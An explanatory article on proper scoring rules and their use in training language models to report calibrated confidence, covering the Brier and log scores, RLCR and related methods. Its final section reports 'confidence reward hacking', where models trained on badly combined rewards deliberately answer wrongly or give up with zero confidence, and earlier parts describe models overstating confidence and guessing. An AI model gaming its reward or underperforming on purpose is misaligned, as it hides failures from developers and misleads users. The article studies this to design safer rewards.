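# Proper scoring rules for AI systems' judgements: which honesty guarantees hold with real evaluators

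## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee?

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a stated probability a score based on what then happened. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasts, economists to learn what people believe, and forecasting platforms to compare their users. A scoring rule is proper if someone who wants the highest average score can do no better than to state the probability they actually hold. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology and note its use today on two large forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus.

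AI researchers have taken up proper scoring rules because a language model can state a confidence along with its answer, and a proper score looks like a way to make that confidence honest. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) describes one arrangement for overseeing AI agents, in which the model reports how likely a proposed action is to succeed, a proper score rewards it for accuracy, and the same report decides whether the model may act. Whether such a report is honest depends on conditions that the basic theorem assumes.

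### Belief, report and score

Take a question with two possible outcomes, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a model's answer is correct. The respondent, a person or a model, has a belief p, the probability it gives to the event. It states a report r, which may differ from p. Then the event happens (y = 1) or fails to happen (y = 0), and the respondent receives the score S(r, y). Two scores account for most of the practice:

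- Brier score: S(r, y) = −(y − r)²
- Log score: S(r, y) = ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) if it does not

With these signs, higher scores are better and a perfect forecast scores 0. Much of the literature uses the opposite signs. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, so a Brier score of 0.21 in their convention is a reward of −0.21 here. Some authors also add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the Brier score.

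The respondent chooses r before it knows y, but it can work out its expected score, p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when honest reporting is the respondent's best strategy, and a strictly proper scoring rule is the simplest example.

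Suppose the respondent believes an event has probability 0.7. The table gives the expected score of five possible reports under the Brier score, the log score and the linear score, which is the probability that the report gave to whatever happened.

| Report | Brier | Log | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.639 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
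| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The Brier and log columns peak at 0.7. The linear column keeps rising with r because its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4r. A respondent who understands the linear rule will therefore claim certainty about anything it thinks more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against the linear score, which is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

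A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can give a dishonest report the same expected score as an honest one. Consider a rule that gives a score of 1 if the outcome the respondent called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. If the respondent's belief is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected score of 0.7. The rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but a report of 0.99 does just as well, so the evaluator learns only whether the belief is above or below 0.5.

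### What a misreport costs

For the Brier score, a little algebra separates the part of the expected score that the respondent controls from the part that it does not:

−[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²] = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on the belief, so the choice of report can't change it. It is the expected penalty due to uncertainty, and it is largest at p = 0.5. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, equal to the squared distance between report and belief. It is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

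Under the log score, a respondent who believes p and reports r has an expected loss of p·ln(p/r) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This loss behaves much like the Brier loss in the middle of the scale but very differently at the ends. A respondent who believes 0.99 and reports 0.999 loses about 0.00008 in expected Brier score and about 0.014 in expected log score, more than 170 times as much. Anyone who worries about false certainty in rare, dangerous cases therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, though its infinite penalty for a single mistake made with complete certainty is awkward.

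Both scores are instances of one construction. Fix a report r and let the belief vary: the expected score is then a straight line in p, and every possible report has its own line. Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest respondent with belief p. Properness means that at each p no other report's line lies above G(p), so the curve G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines, and such an edge is always convex, bending upward like a bowl. The construction also runs backwards. Start from any convex curve G, draw the tangent at r, and pay the respondent who reports r the height of that tangent at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not:

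S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)·G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no other report can beat the honest one. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from a technical restriction on infinite scores, every proper score has this form, and that the strictly proper ones are those whose curve is strictly convex. The curve G(p) = −p(1 − p) gives the Brier score, and G(p) = p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) gives the log score. For the linear score, an honest respondent's expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is also convex. But the line for a report of 0.7 has slope 0.4 where the curve has slope 0.8, so it crosses the curve, and a dishonest report can have a higher expected score than the honest one.

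In this picture the misreporting cost is the vertical gap, at the respondent's belief, between the curve and the tangent drawn at the report:

D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)·(p − r)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. It is the entire penalty a proper score imposes for dishonesty, so it matters whenever another incentive affects the report.

That penalty is small near the truth. Under the Brier score an error of 0.1 costs 0.01, and an error of 0.01 costs 0.0001. Waghmare and Ziegel show that smooth proper scores in general behave this way: close to the honest report the cost grows with the square of the error, at a rate set by the curvature of G. (For a yes-or-no question the factor is half the second derivative of G; their general formula prints a quarter where it should have a half.)

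A result that Gneiting and Raftery take from Schervish (1989) helps explain why a small misreport lowers the expected score only slightly. A proper score is equivalent to a weighted sum of the results of many yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold q, where one acts if the report exceeds q. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 changes only the decisions with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8. Someone who believes 0.7 is nearly indifferent about those, so getting them wrong does little harm. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights them by 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit towards 0 and 1, so it penalises false certainty severely.

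Chance can easily hide an expected loss this small. Suppose two respondents both believe an event has a probability of 0.7, but one reports 0.7 and the other reports 0.8. If their belief is right, the event happens seven times in ten on average, and the exaggerator scores higher each time, with −0.04 against −0.09. The honest respondent scores higher the other three times, with −0.49 against −0.64. Honesty therefore has an average advantage of 0.01 per question, but the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't reduce this number, because it increases the advantage and the standard deviation by the same factor.

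Strict propriety also does not determine which score to use when no forecaster is exactly right. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.1, and one forecaster reports 0.001 and another 0.25. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher (their expected losses exceed a perfect forecaster's by 0.010 and 0.023), while the log score ranks the second higher (0.37 and 0.07). Both scores would rank a perfect forecaster above these two. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the choice of score must depend on how the forecasts will be used, and that no amount of data resolves such disagreements.

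### Honest reports and calibrated reports

A language model may not have beliefs in the sense that a weather forecaster does, but the theorem can be stated without them. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version in which a respondent sees an input before each report, and the inputs and outcomes follow a fixed joint distribution. A strictly proper score then has its highest average exactly when the report for each input equals the probability of the event given that input. For a trained model, p can stand for this conditional probability, to the extent that the model can tell inputs apart.

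Calibration, unlike honesty, is a property of many reports taken together. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens about 30 percent of the time when they say 0.3, and likewise for other probabilities. A single report is honest if r = p. A quiz player who sincerely gives 0.9 to answers that turn out right 60 percent of the time is honest but badly calibrated. The terms are easy to confuse because some authors use "calibrated" to mean honest. Lovén and Tarkoma, for example, call a report calibrated when it equals the reporter's own probability, and add that they do not mean the long-run agreement that forecasters mean by the term.

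The reverse case, a calibrated but dishonest forecaster, is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn from the reports. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery describe such base-rate forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, their word for how concentrated a forecast is. This forecaster's average Brier score is −0.21.

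A second forecaster can tell damp mornings, when the chance of rain is 0.5, from dry ones, when it is 0.1. Each kind makes up half the year. Reporting those probabilities honestly scores −0.17 on average. If this forecaster reported the base rate of 0.3 every day, the forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated, but every report would be dishonest and the average score would fall to −0.21. A third forecaster has the same knowledge but exaggerates, reporting 0.6 on damp mornings and 0 on dry ones. This scores −0.18 on average, which is worse than honest reporting but better than the perfectly calibrated base rate.

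Meteorologists split the average score into three parts, which makes the comparison exact. The average score equals discrimination minus miscalibration minus uncertainty, which is Waghmare and Ziegel's formula with the signs reversed so that higher is better. Uncertainty is 0.21 for all three forecasters because it depends only on the town's weather. Discrimination measures how much the frequency of rain differs between days with different reports. It is 0 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.04 for the other two. Only the exaggerator is miscalibrated, by 0.01. The Brier score therefore ranks the exaggerator above the base-rate forecaster, whereas a measure of calibration alone would reverse that order.

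### Where the theory comes from

Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau opened *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by observing that the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. I. J. Good followed with the log score in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy stated the general principle and characterised the proper scores for any finite set of outcomes.

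Work on educational testing led to the same idea. A multiple-choice test can reveal partial knowledge if pupils assign a probability to each answer and have no reason to misstate those probabilities. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, studied scoring systems under which a student at any level of knowledge maximises the expected score if and only if they state their probabilities honestly. The word "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

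Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities made the subject part of the foundations of statistics. The first nine of its ten sections are mathematics, and the tenth is titled "Practical sidelights". According to Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on that last section, the paper grew out of at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti. Gneiting and Raftery later made the convex representation rigorous for general outcomes, in a 2005 technical report published as a journal article in 2007.

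### The conditions

The proof above assumes a belief p, a payment S(r, y), and a respondent who cares only about the average payment weighted by p. In practice, these assumptions amount to six conditions.

1. **Someone observes the outcome.** The payment is a function of y. A question that nobody ever settles has no y, and neither does a forecast of what would have followed from a decision that nobody took.

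2. **The evaluator records the outcome correctly.** The evaluator is the person, program or model that decides which y goes into the formula. The respondent's pay depends on the recorded outcome, so its best report is the probability of a recorded yes, which equals the probability of a true yes only if the record is reliable.

3. **The score is the respondent's only stake in the report.** A side payment that depends on the outcome alone does no damage, because the respondent cannot alter it by reporting differently. A side payment that depends on the report does. Add to the Brier score a bonus of 0.1 times r, and the best report becomes p + 0.05 for every belief up to 0.95. Even a tiny bonus of this kind has an effect, because the misreporting cost is level at the honest report: the first step of exaggeration is almost free while the bonus accrues at a steady rate. Lovén and Tarkoma note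 that a shift like this destroys no information as long as the report stays clear of the ends of the scale, since an evaluator who knows the bonus can subtract it. An evaluator who does not know about the bonus will take the inflated number at face value.

4. **The report does not affect the outcome.** The derivation held p fixed while r varied. If stating a higher probability makes the event more or less likely, p moves with r and the honest report need not be the best one, supposing it is even clear which report would count as honest.

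5. **The respondent maximises the expected score itself.** Adding up proper scores over many questions is harmless. Other transformations usually are not. A forecaster who wants to finish first in a field cares about rank, and a risk-averse person cares about a curved function of the money. Even a plain rescaling can do damage. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which meteorologists compute by dividing a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from gaming it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

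6. **The respondent, or the training process, finds the best report.** The theorem locates the maximum and gives no assurance that anyone reaches it. A person may not understand the formula, and a training procedure that adjusts a language model on a finite sample of scores may stop short or settle on the wrong report. With a cost of one hundredth for an error of a tenth, neither gets much of a push over the last stretch.

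## How is a language model trained on its stated confidence?

Exam-style questions with known answers come close to meeting these conditions. A program can check the model's answer against an answer key, the stated confidence doesn't change whether the answer is right, and the developer can make the score the model's only reward. The remaining condition, the sixth, is that training leads the model to the honest report, and several research groups have tested this since 2025.

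### Why guessing costs nothing

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a question several times, a program checks each answer against the answer key, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

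Under this reward, an answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never does worse than saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice test. Its example is a widely used chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, all of them wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing one still earns more on average than "I don't know".

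The reward in RLVR also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with RLVR and then asked it how sure it was of each answer. It almost always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1, though only 63 percent of its answers were right.

### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues add a Brier score to the correctness reward and call the result reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). For each question, the model does four things in order:

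1. It reasons about the problem.
2. It gives an answer.
3. It analyses what might be wrong with that answer.
4. It states a confidence q, between 0 and 1, that the answer is right.

A program then checks the answer. If the model's stated confidence is q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.99 if the answer is right and −0.81 if it is wrong, while a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.75 or −0.25.

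If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score's penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at q = p. For any given answer, the model therefore does best by stating its honest confidence, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 0.6 probability of being right and another has 0.3, the first can earn 0.36 on average and the second at most 0.09.

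The same argument works for any bounded proper score, as long as the bonus for a correct answer is large enough. It fails for the log score, under which a model that is unlikely to be right can score higher by deliberately answering wrong.

RLCR still rewards guessing slightly more than not answering, but the guess now comes with low stated confidence. A guess with a 2 percent chance of being right, honestly labelled, gets an average reward of 0.0004, while a non-answer with zero confidence gets 0. Because the expected reward is p squared, RLCR also weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 0.05 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.0075 under RLCR.

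The model is not told what p is. For each question, Damani and colleagues sample 32 responses and compare their rewards. They also reward responses for following the required layout, which is harmless because that reward does not depend on q. If the model is right on 60 percent of questions of a recognisable kind, responses that state 0.6 will earn 0.09 more on average than responses that state 0.9, and training will gradually favour them.

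### How well RLCR works

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two paragraphs. To make some questions uncertain, the researchers deleted one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The other training set had 15,000 mathematics problems, all with numerical answers to reduce errors by the checking program, which can make training unstable.

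The researchers compared RLCR with the original model, with RLVR alone, and with RLVR paired with a separate classifier, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, that learned to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into ten bins by stated confidence, then averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight. In the table, "familiar" tests resemble the training questions, and "unfamiliar" ones come from five or six other datasets.

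| Training set | Method | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
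| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR + classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as expected when a model's stated confidence is near 100% on every answer. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 but lowered accuracy by about one point.

The fall in ECE overstates the improvement. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 0.621 confidence would, like the base-rate forecaster, have an ECE of zero, and its average Brier score would be about −0.235. RLCR scored −0.21 and RLVR −0.37, so most of RLCR's advantage could have come from learning the right overall level of confidence. RLCR also learned something about individual questions. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the RLCR model had assigned higher confidence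 to the right one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the RLVR model, which is no better than chance.

The classifier is a stronger baseline than plain RLVR because it was trained to estimate confidence. On mathematics, it matched RLCR's ECE and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better (78 percent against 67). But RLCR needs only one model, and its confidence is more reliable on unfamiliar questions.

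On unfamiliar datasets, the better-calibrated model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average (an ECE of 0.21). Damani and colleagues acknowledge that this error is often high in absolute terms, and that the model may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The averages also include CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, on which the RLVR model looked well calibrated by chance. It habitually claimed near-certainty, and every method was right about 90 percent of the time on that dataset.

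RLCR changes the reward and also adds a request to the prompt for an analysis of possible mistakes. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the RLVR model the same prompt, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward, though the analysis helped.

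The size of the gain depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 under RLVR and 0.09 under RLCR, but with the newer Qwen3-8B it was 0.36 and 0.23. To improve the written analyses, the researchers first trained the mathematics model on 500 sample analyses by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions dropped to 43.8 percent. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line instruction not to do this brought accuracy back up to 49.8 percent.

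### Training the confidence alone

RLCR rewards the answer and the confidence together, whereas *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) rewards only the confidence. The model first answers the question. Training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only how the model states its confidence, as a whole number from 0 to 10. Because the reward does not affect how the model chooses its answer, the model cannot learn to give bad answers to increase its reward. The method is also not designed to improve accuracy.

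The reward is the log score. The researchers clip the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties. On an eleven-point scale, this changes only 0 and 10. A model raises its expected reward by answering 10 instead of 9 only if it is at least 97.8 percent sure. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 95 percent, halfway between 90 and 100 percent.

Training Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.02 and left its accuracy at 63 percent. A probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right, also reached an ECE of 0.02. The trained model was better than the probe at telling right answers from wrong ones. It was also better calibrated on a new subject, medical exam questions, with an ECE of 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the probe and 0.45 for the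 original model. On CommonsenseQA, however, training barely changed the ECE, which was 0.28 before and 0.29 after.

Damani and colleagues tried a version of this approach that used the Brier score instead of the log score. They took a model already trained with RLVR and rewarded only its analysis and confidence. The ECE was 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.25 on unfamiliar datasets, slightly worse than RLCR in both cases. One explanation they offer is that RLVR makes a model's outputs less varied, which makes the model a poor starting point for more reinforcement learning.

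Training on a proper score does not require reinforcement learning at all. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the fact that a language model gives every possible next token, or piece of text, a probability before it produces one. When the model is about to state its confidence as a percentage, they read off the probabilities w₀, w₁, …, w₁₀₀ that it gives to the numbers 0 to 100. They then compute the Brier score the model would receive on average if it picked a number at random with those probabilities:

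−Σ wᵢ(y − i/100)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. The formula lets them calculate directly how each weight in the model should change, so they need only one response per question.

This rewards honesty because the model's expected score is an average of the expected scores of the numbers it might state, weighted by how likely it is to state each one. The average is highest when the model always states the number with the highest expected score. A number's expected Brier score falls with its squared distance from p, the probability that the answer is right, so the best number is the one nearest to p. For example, a model whose answer has a 66.7 percent chance of being right should say 67.

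Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. Across the four unfamiliar datasets, the average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.21 for Ministral and from 0.31 to 0.25 for Qwen. The theorem applies equally to all three models, so the weak result for Qwen must come from the training. Li and colleagues note that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the architecture and the optimisation. Accuracy also fell slightly, in Llama's case from 71 to 67 percent on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning.

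RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA with a Qwen2.5-7B model. Damani and colleagues gave the model paragraphs to read and trained it on 20,000 questions with 32 attempts at each, whereas the ConfTuner prompt contained only the question. Because of these differences, the result does not show that reinforcement learning is ten times better than ConfTuner.

A model can also be trained to state its confidence in another model's answers. Li and colleagues trained Llama to judge the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose weights they could not change. Across five datasets, Llama's confidence in those answers had an average ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence. A separate model's confidence may be enough for someone who only wants to know how far to trust an answer.

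### Several answers at once

A doctor with incomplete information would rather have a list of possible diagnoses than a single guess. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to this case. In one example, a patient is underweight, has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.40 and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.30 each.

The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. If the model lists K answers, an answer with probability p of being correct and an honest confidence adds p − p(1 − p)/K to the reward on average. This rises with p, so the best response lists the K most likely answers and states each one's probability as its confidence. When only one answer can be correct, a formatting rule requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1, which honest confidences already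 do.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared its confidence in the top one with the confidence of a model trained to give a single answer. On medical diagnosis both were well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 for the three-answer model and 0.02 for the single-answer model. On programming tasks both errors were large, though the three-answer model's was smaller (0.37 against 0.53). The three-answer model's lists of diagnoses contained more correct answers than three separate attempts by the single-answer model, but its top diagnosis was right less often (43 percent against 55 percent).

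On HotpotQA, calibration was worse with three answers (ECE 0.31) than with one (0.13). Puri and colleagues had removed at least one necessary paragraph from every question, and fewer than 30 percent of the lists contained the right answer. Honest confidences would therefore have added up to less than 0.3 on average, but the model's kept adding up to 1. They attribute this to a strong prior tendency in the model. Lower totals would have received a higher reward, but the model did not explore enough during training to find them.

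### Announced penalties for wrong answers

Another remedy is to change the test. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A wrong answer therefore loses 1 point when t = 0.5 and 9 points when t = 0.9. The same four researchers restated the case against accuracy-based tests in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026).

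An answer with probability p of being right now earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when the model's confidence p exceeds the announced threshold t, so the model should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. Ordinary grading is the special case t = 0, in which a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score.

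A single threshold shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. Damani and colleagues trained a model with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling these rewards and subtracting 1 gives the rewards for t = 0.5. When they then asked this model for numerical confidences, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31. The comparison with RLCR is a little unfair because they had not trained this model to give such numbers, but it shows that learning when to abstain does not by itself produce calibrated confidence.

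Using many thresholds solves this problem, and one way of averaging over them gives exactly the RLCR reward. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence q before it knows t. The examiner then draws t at random between 0 and 1 with probability density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones. If t is below q, the answer counts. Otherwise the examiner treats it as an abstention, which earns 0. Averaged over t, a right answer earns

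∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t)·t/(1 − t) dt = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q²

A model trained with RLCR is therefore in the same position as one taking Kalai and colleagues' test at a random, unannounced threshold. Here, each yes-or-no decision in Schervish's weighted sum is whether to answer at threshold t.

The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, and the weight's factor of 1 − t cancels that growth. If the examiner drew thresholds uniformly instead, a right answer would earn q and a wrong one q + ln(1 − q). That rule is also strictly proper, but its penalties are unbounded, like those of the log score.

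The two schemes still produce different behaviour. A model that has learned to follow announced thresholds decides whether to answer, while an RLCR model states its confidence and leaves that decision to someone else. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) lists RLCR's need for an external decision rule as a drawback. It also reports that an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues to put the threshold in the prompt failed because the model did not learn to behave differently at different thresholds. It claims that a new training method succeeds.

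If the stated confidence q is calibrated, the external rule can simply accept the answer when q exceeds the threshold t. Getting calibrated confidence on the questions users actually ask is harder. With an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, a user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 cannot count on nine in ten of them being right.

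## Why can a proper score teach a model to answer wrongly or overstate its confidence?

A language model trained with RLCR chooses both its answer and its confidence, so unlike a weather forecaster, it has some control over the outcome it is predicting. The Brier score alone gives a perfect 0 to a wrong answer with zero confidence, just as it does to a right answer with full confidence, and a wrong answer is much easier to produce.

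Adding a reward for right answers solves the problem only if the reward is large enough. If it is too small, a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly or declining to answer, while stating low confidence, than by trying to answer correctly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. It can happen even when the answer key has no mistakes.

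### When giving up pays

Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration doubles the Brier term in RLCR. A right answer with confidence q now earns 1 − 2(1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −2q². For any given answer, the best confidence to state is still p, the probability that the answer is right. But an honest attempt now earns, on average,

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

An honest attempt scores below zero on average whenever the model's chance of being right, p, is below 0.5. If p is 0.3, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average, while writing "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0.

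Adding the log score to a reward of 1 for a right answer can make a model better off answering wrongly on purpose. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.648. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so a model with a 60% chance of being right does better by failing on purpose.

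RLCR has no such break-even point because an honest attempt earns p² in expectation, which is never negative and always rises with p. Under a proper score, the curve G(p), an honest respondent's expected score, must bend upward but need not rise. For the Brier score, G starts at 0, falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5 and then climbs back to 0. A reward of 1 for right answers adds p to the curve, which is just enough to cancel its initial slope of −1. RLCR therefore gives the Brier score the largest weight that keeps the expected reward from falling as p rises. The log score's curve is infinitely steep at p = 0, so no fixed reward for right answers can cancel its slope there.

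### Which combined rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues consider any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one. They call it non-hackable if it has three properties:

1. Interpretability: f rises with the stated confidence, and g falls.
2. Proper scoring: for every p, the expected reward is highest at q = p.
3. Best effort: the expected reward for an honest attempt, G(p) = p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p), rises with p.

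A weaker version of the definition allows these quantities to stay constant and other reports to tie with the honest one. RLVR's reward of 1 or 0 meets this weaker version because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

Their main theorem applies to rewards that change smoothly with q. Such a reward is non-hackable in the weak sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The ratios f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are equal at every q. Call their common value h(q).
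- h(q) is never positive.
- As q approaches 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: f(0) ≥ g(0).

If h(q) is negative everywhere, the reward is non-hackable in the strict sense too.

The first two conditions make the reward proper. Together they imply that the expected reward changes with q at the rate (q − p)·h(q). When h is negative, the expected reward rises until q reaches p and falls after that.

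The third condition takes care of effort. The slope of G at p works out as f(p) − g(p), the difference between what a right and a wrong answer earn. Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere. A developer who starts with a proper score therefore has only one thing to check: whether a right answer with no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer with no confidence. (Interpretability needs no separate check, because Tan and colleagues prove that it follows from proper scoring.)

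| Reward | Right answer, q near 0 | Wrong answer, q near 0 | An honest attempt beats giving up when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 1 | 0 | p > 0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0 | 0 | p > 0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −1 | 0 | p > 0.5 |
| Correctness + log | −∞ | 0 | p > 0.648 |
| Brier alone | −1 | 0 | never |

RLCR and other safe rewards can be built from Kalai and colleagues' tests with announced penalties. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that is non-hackable in the weak sense is a weighted combination of such tests at different thresholds, plus a fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. At any one threshold, a better chance of being right never lowers the reward the model can expect, and this stays true when the tests are combined.

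### Models that learned to give up

To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards in practice, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. In HotpotQA-Modified, easy questions keep both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. The table shows the model's accuracy on this dataset after training with different rewards.

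| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. With the Brier term doubled, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as we would expect if the model was giving up on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

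When a model is probably wrong, a developer might welcome "Unknown" instead of an invented answer. The checking program marks both as wrong, so the reward does not favour the harmless one. Tan and colleagues also warn that developers could miss this kind of selective failure if overall accuracy rises during training.

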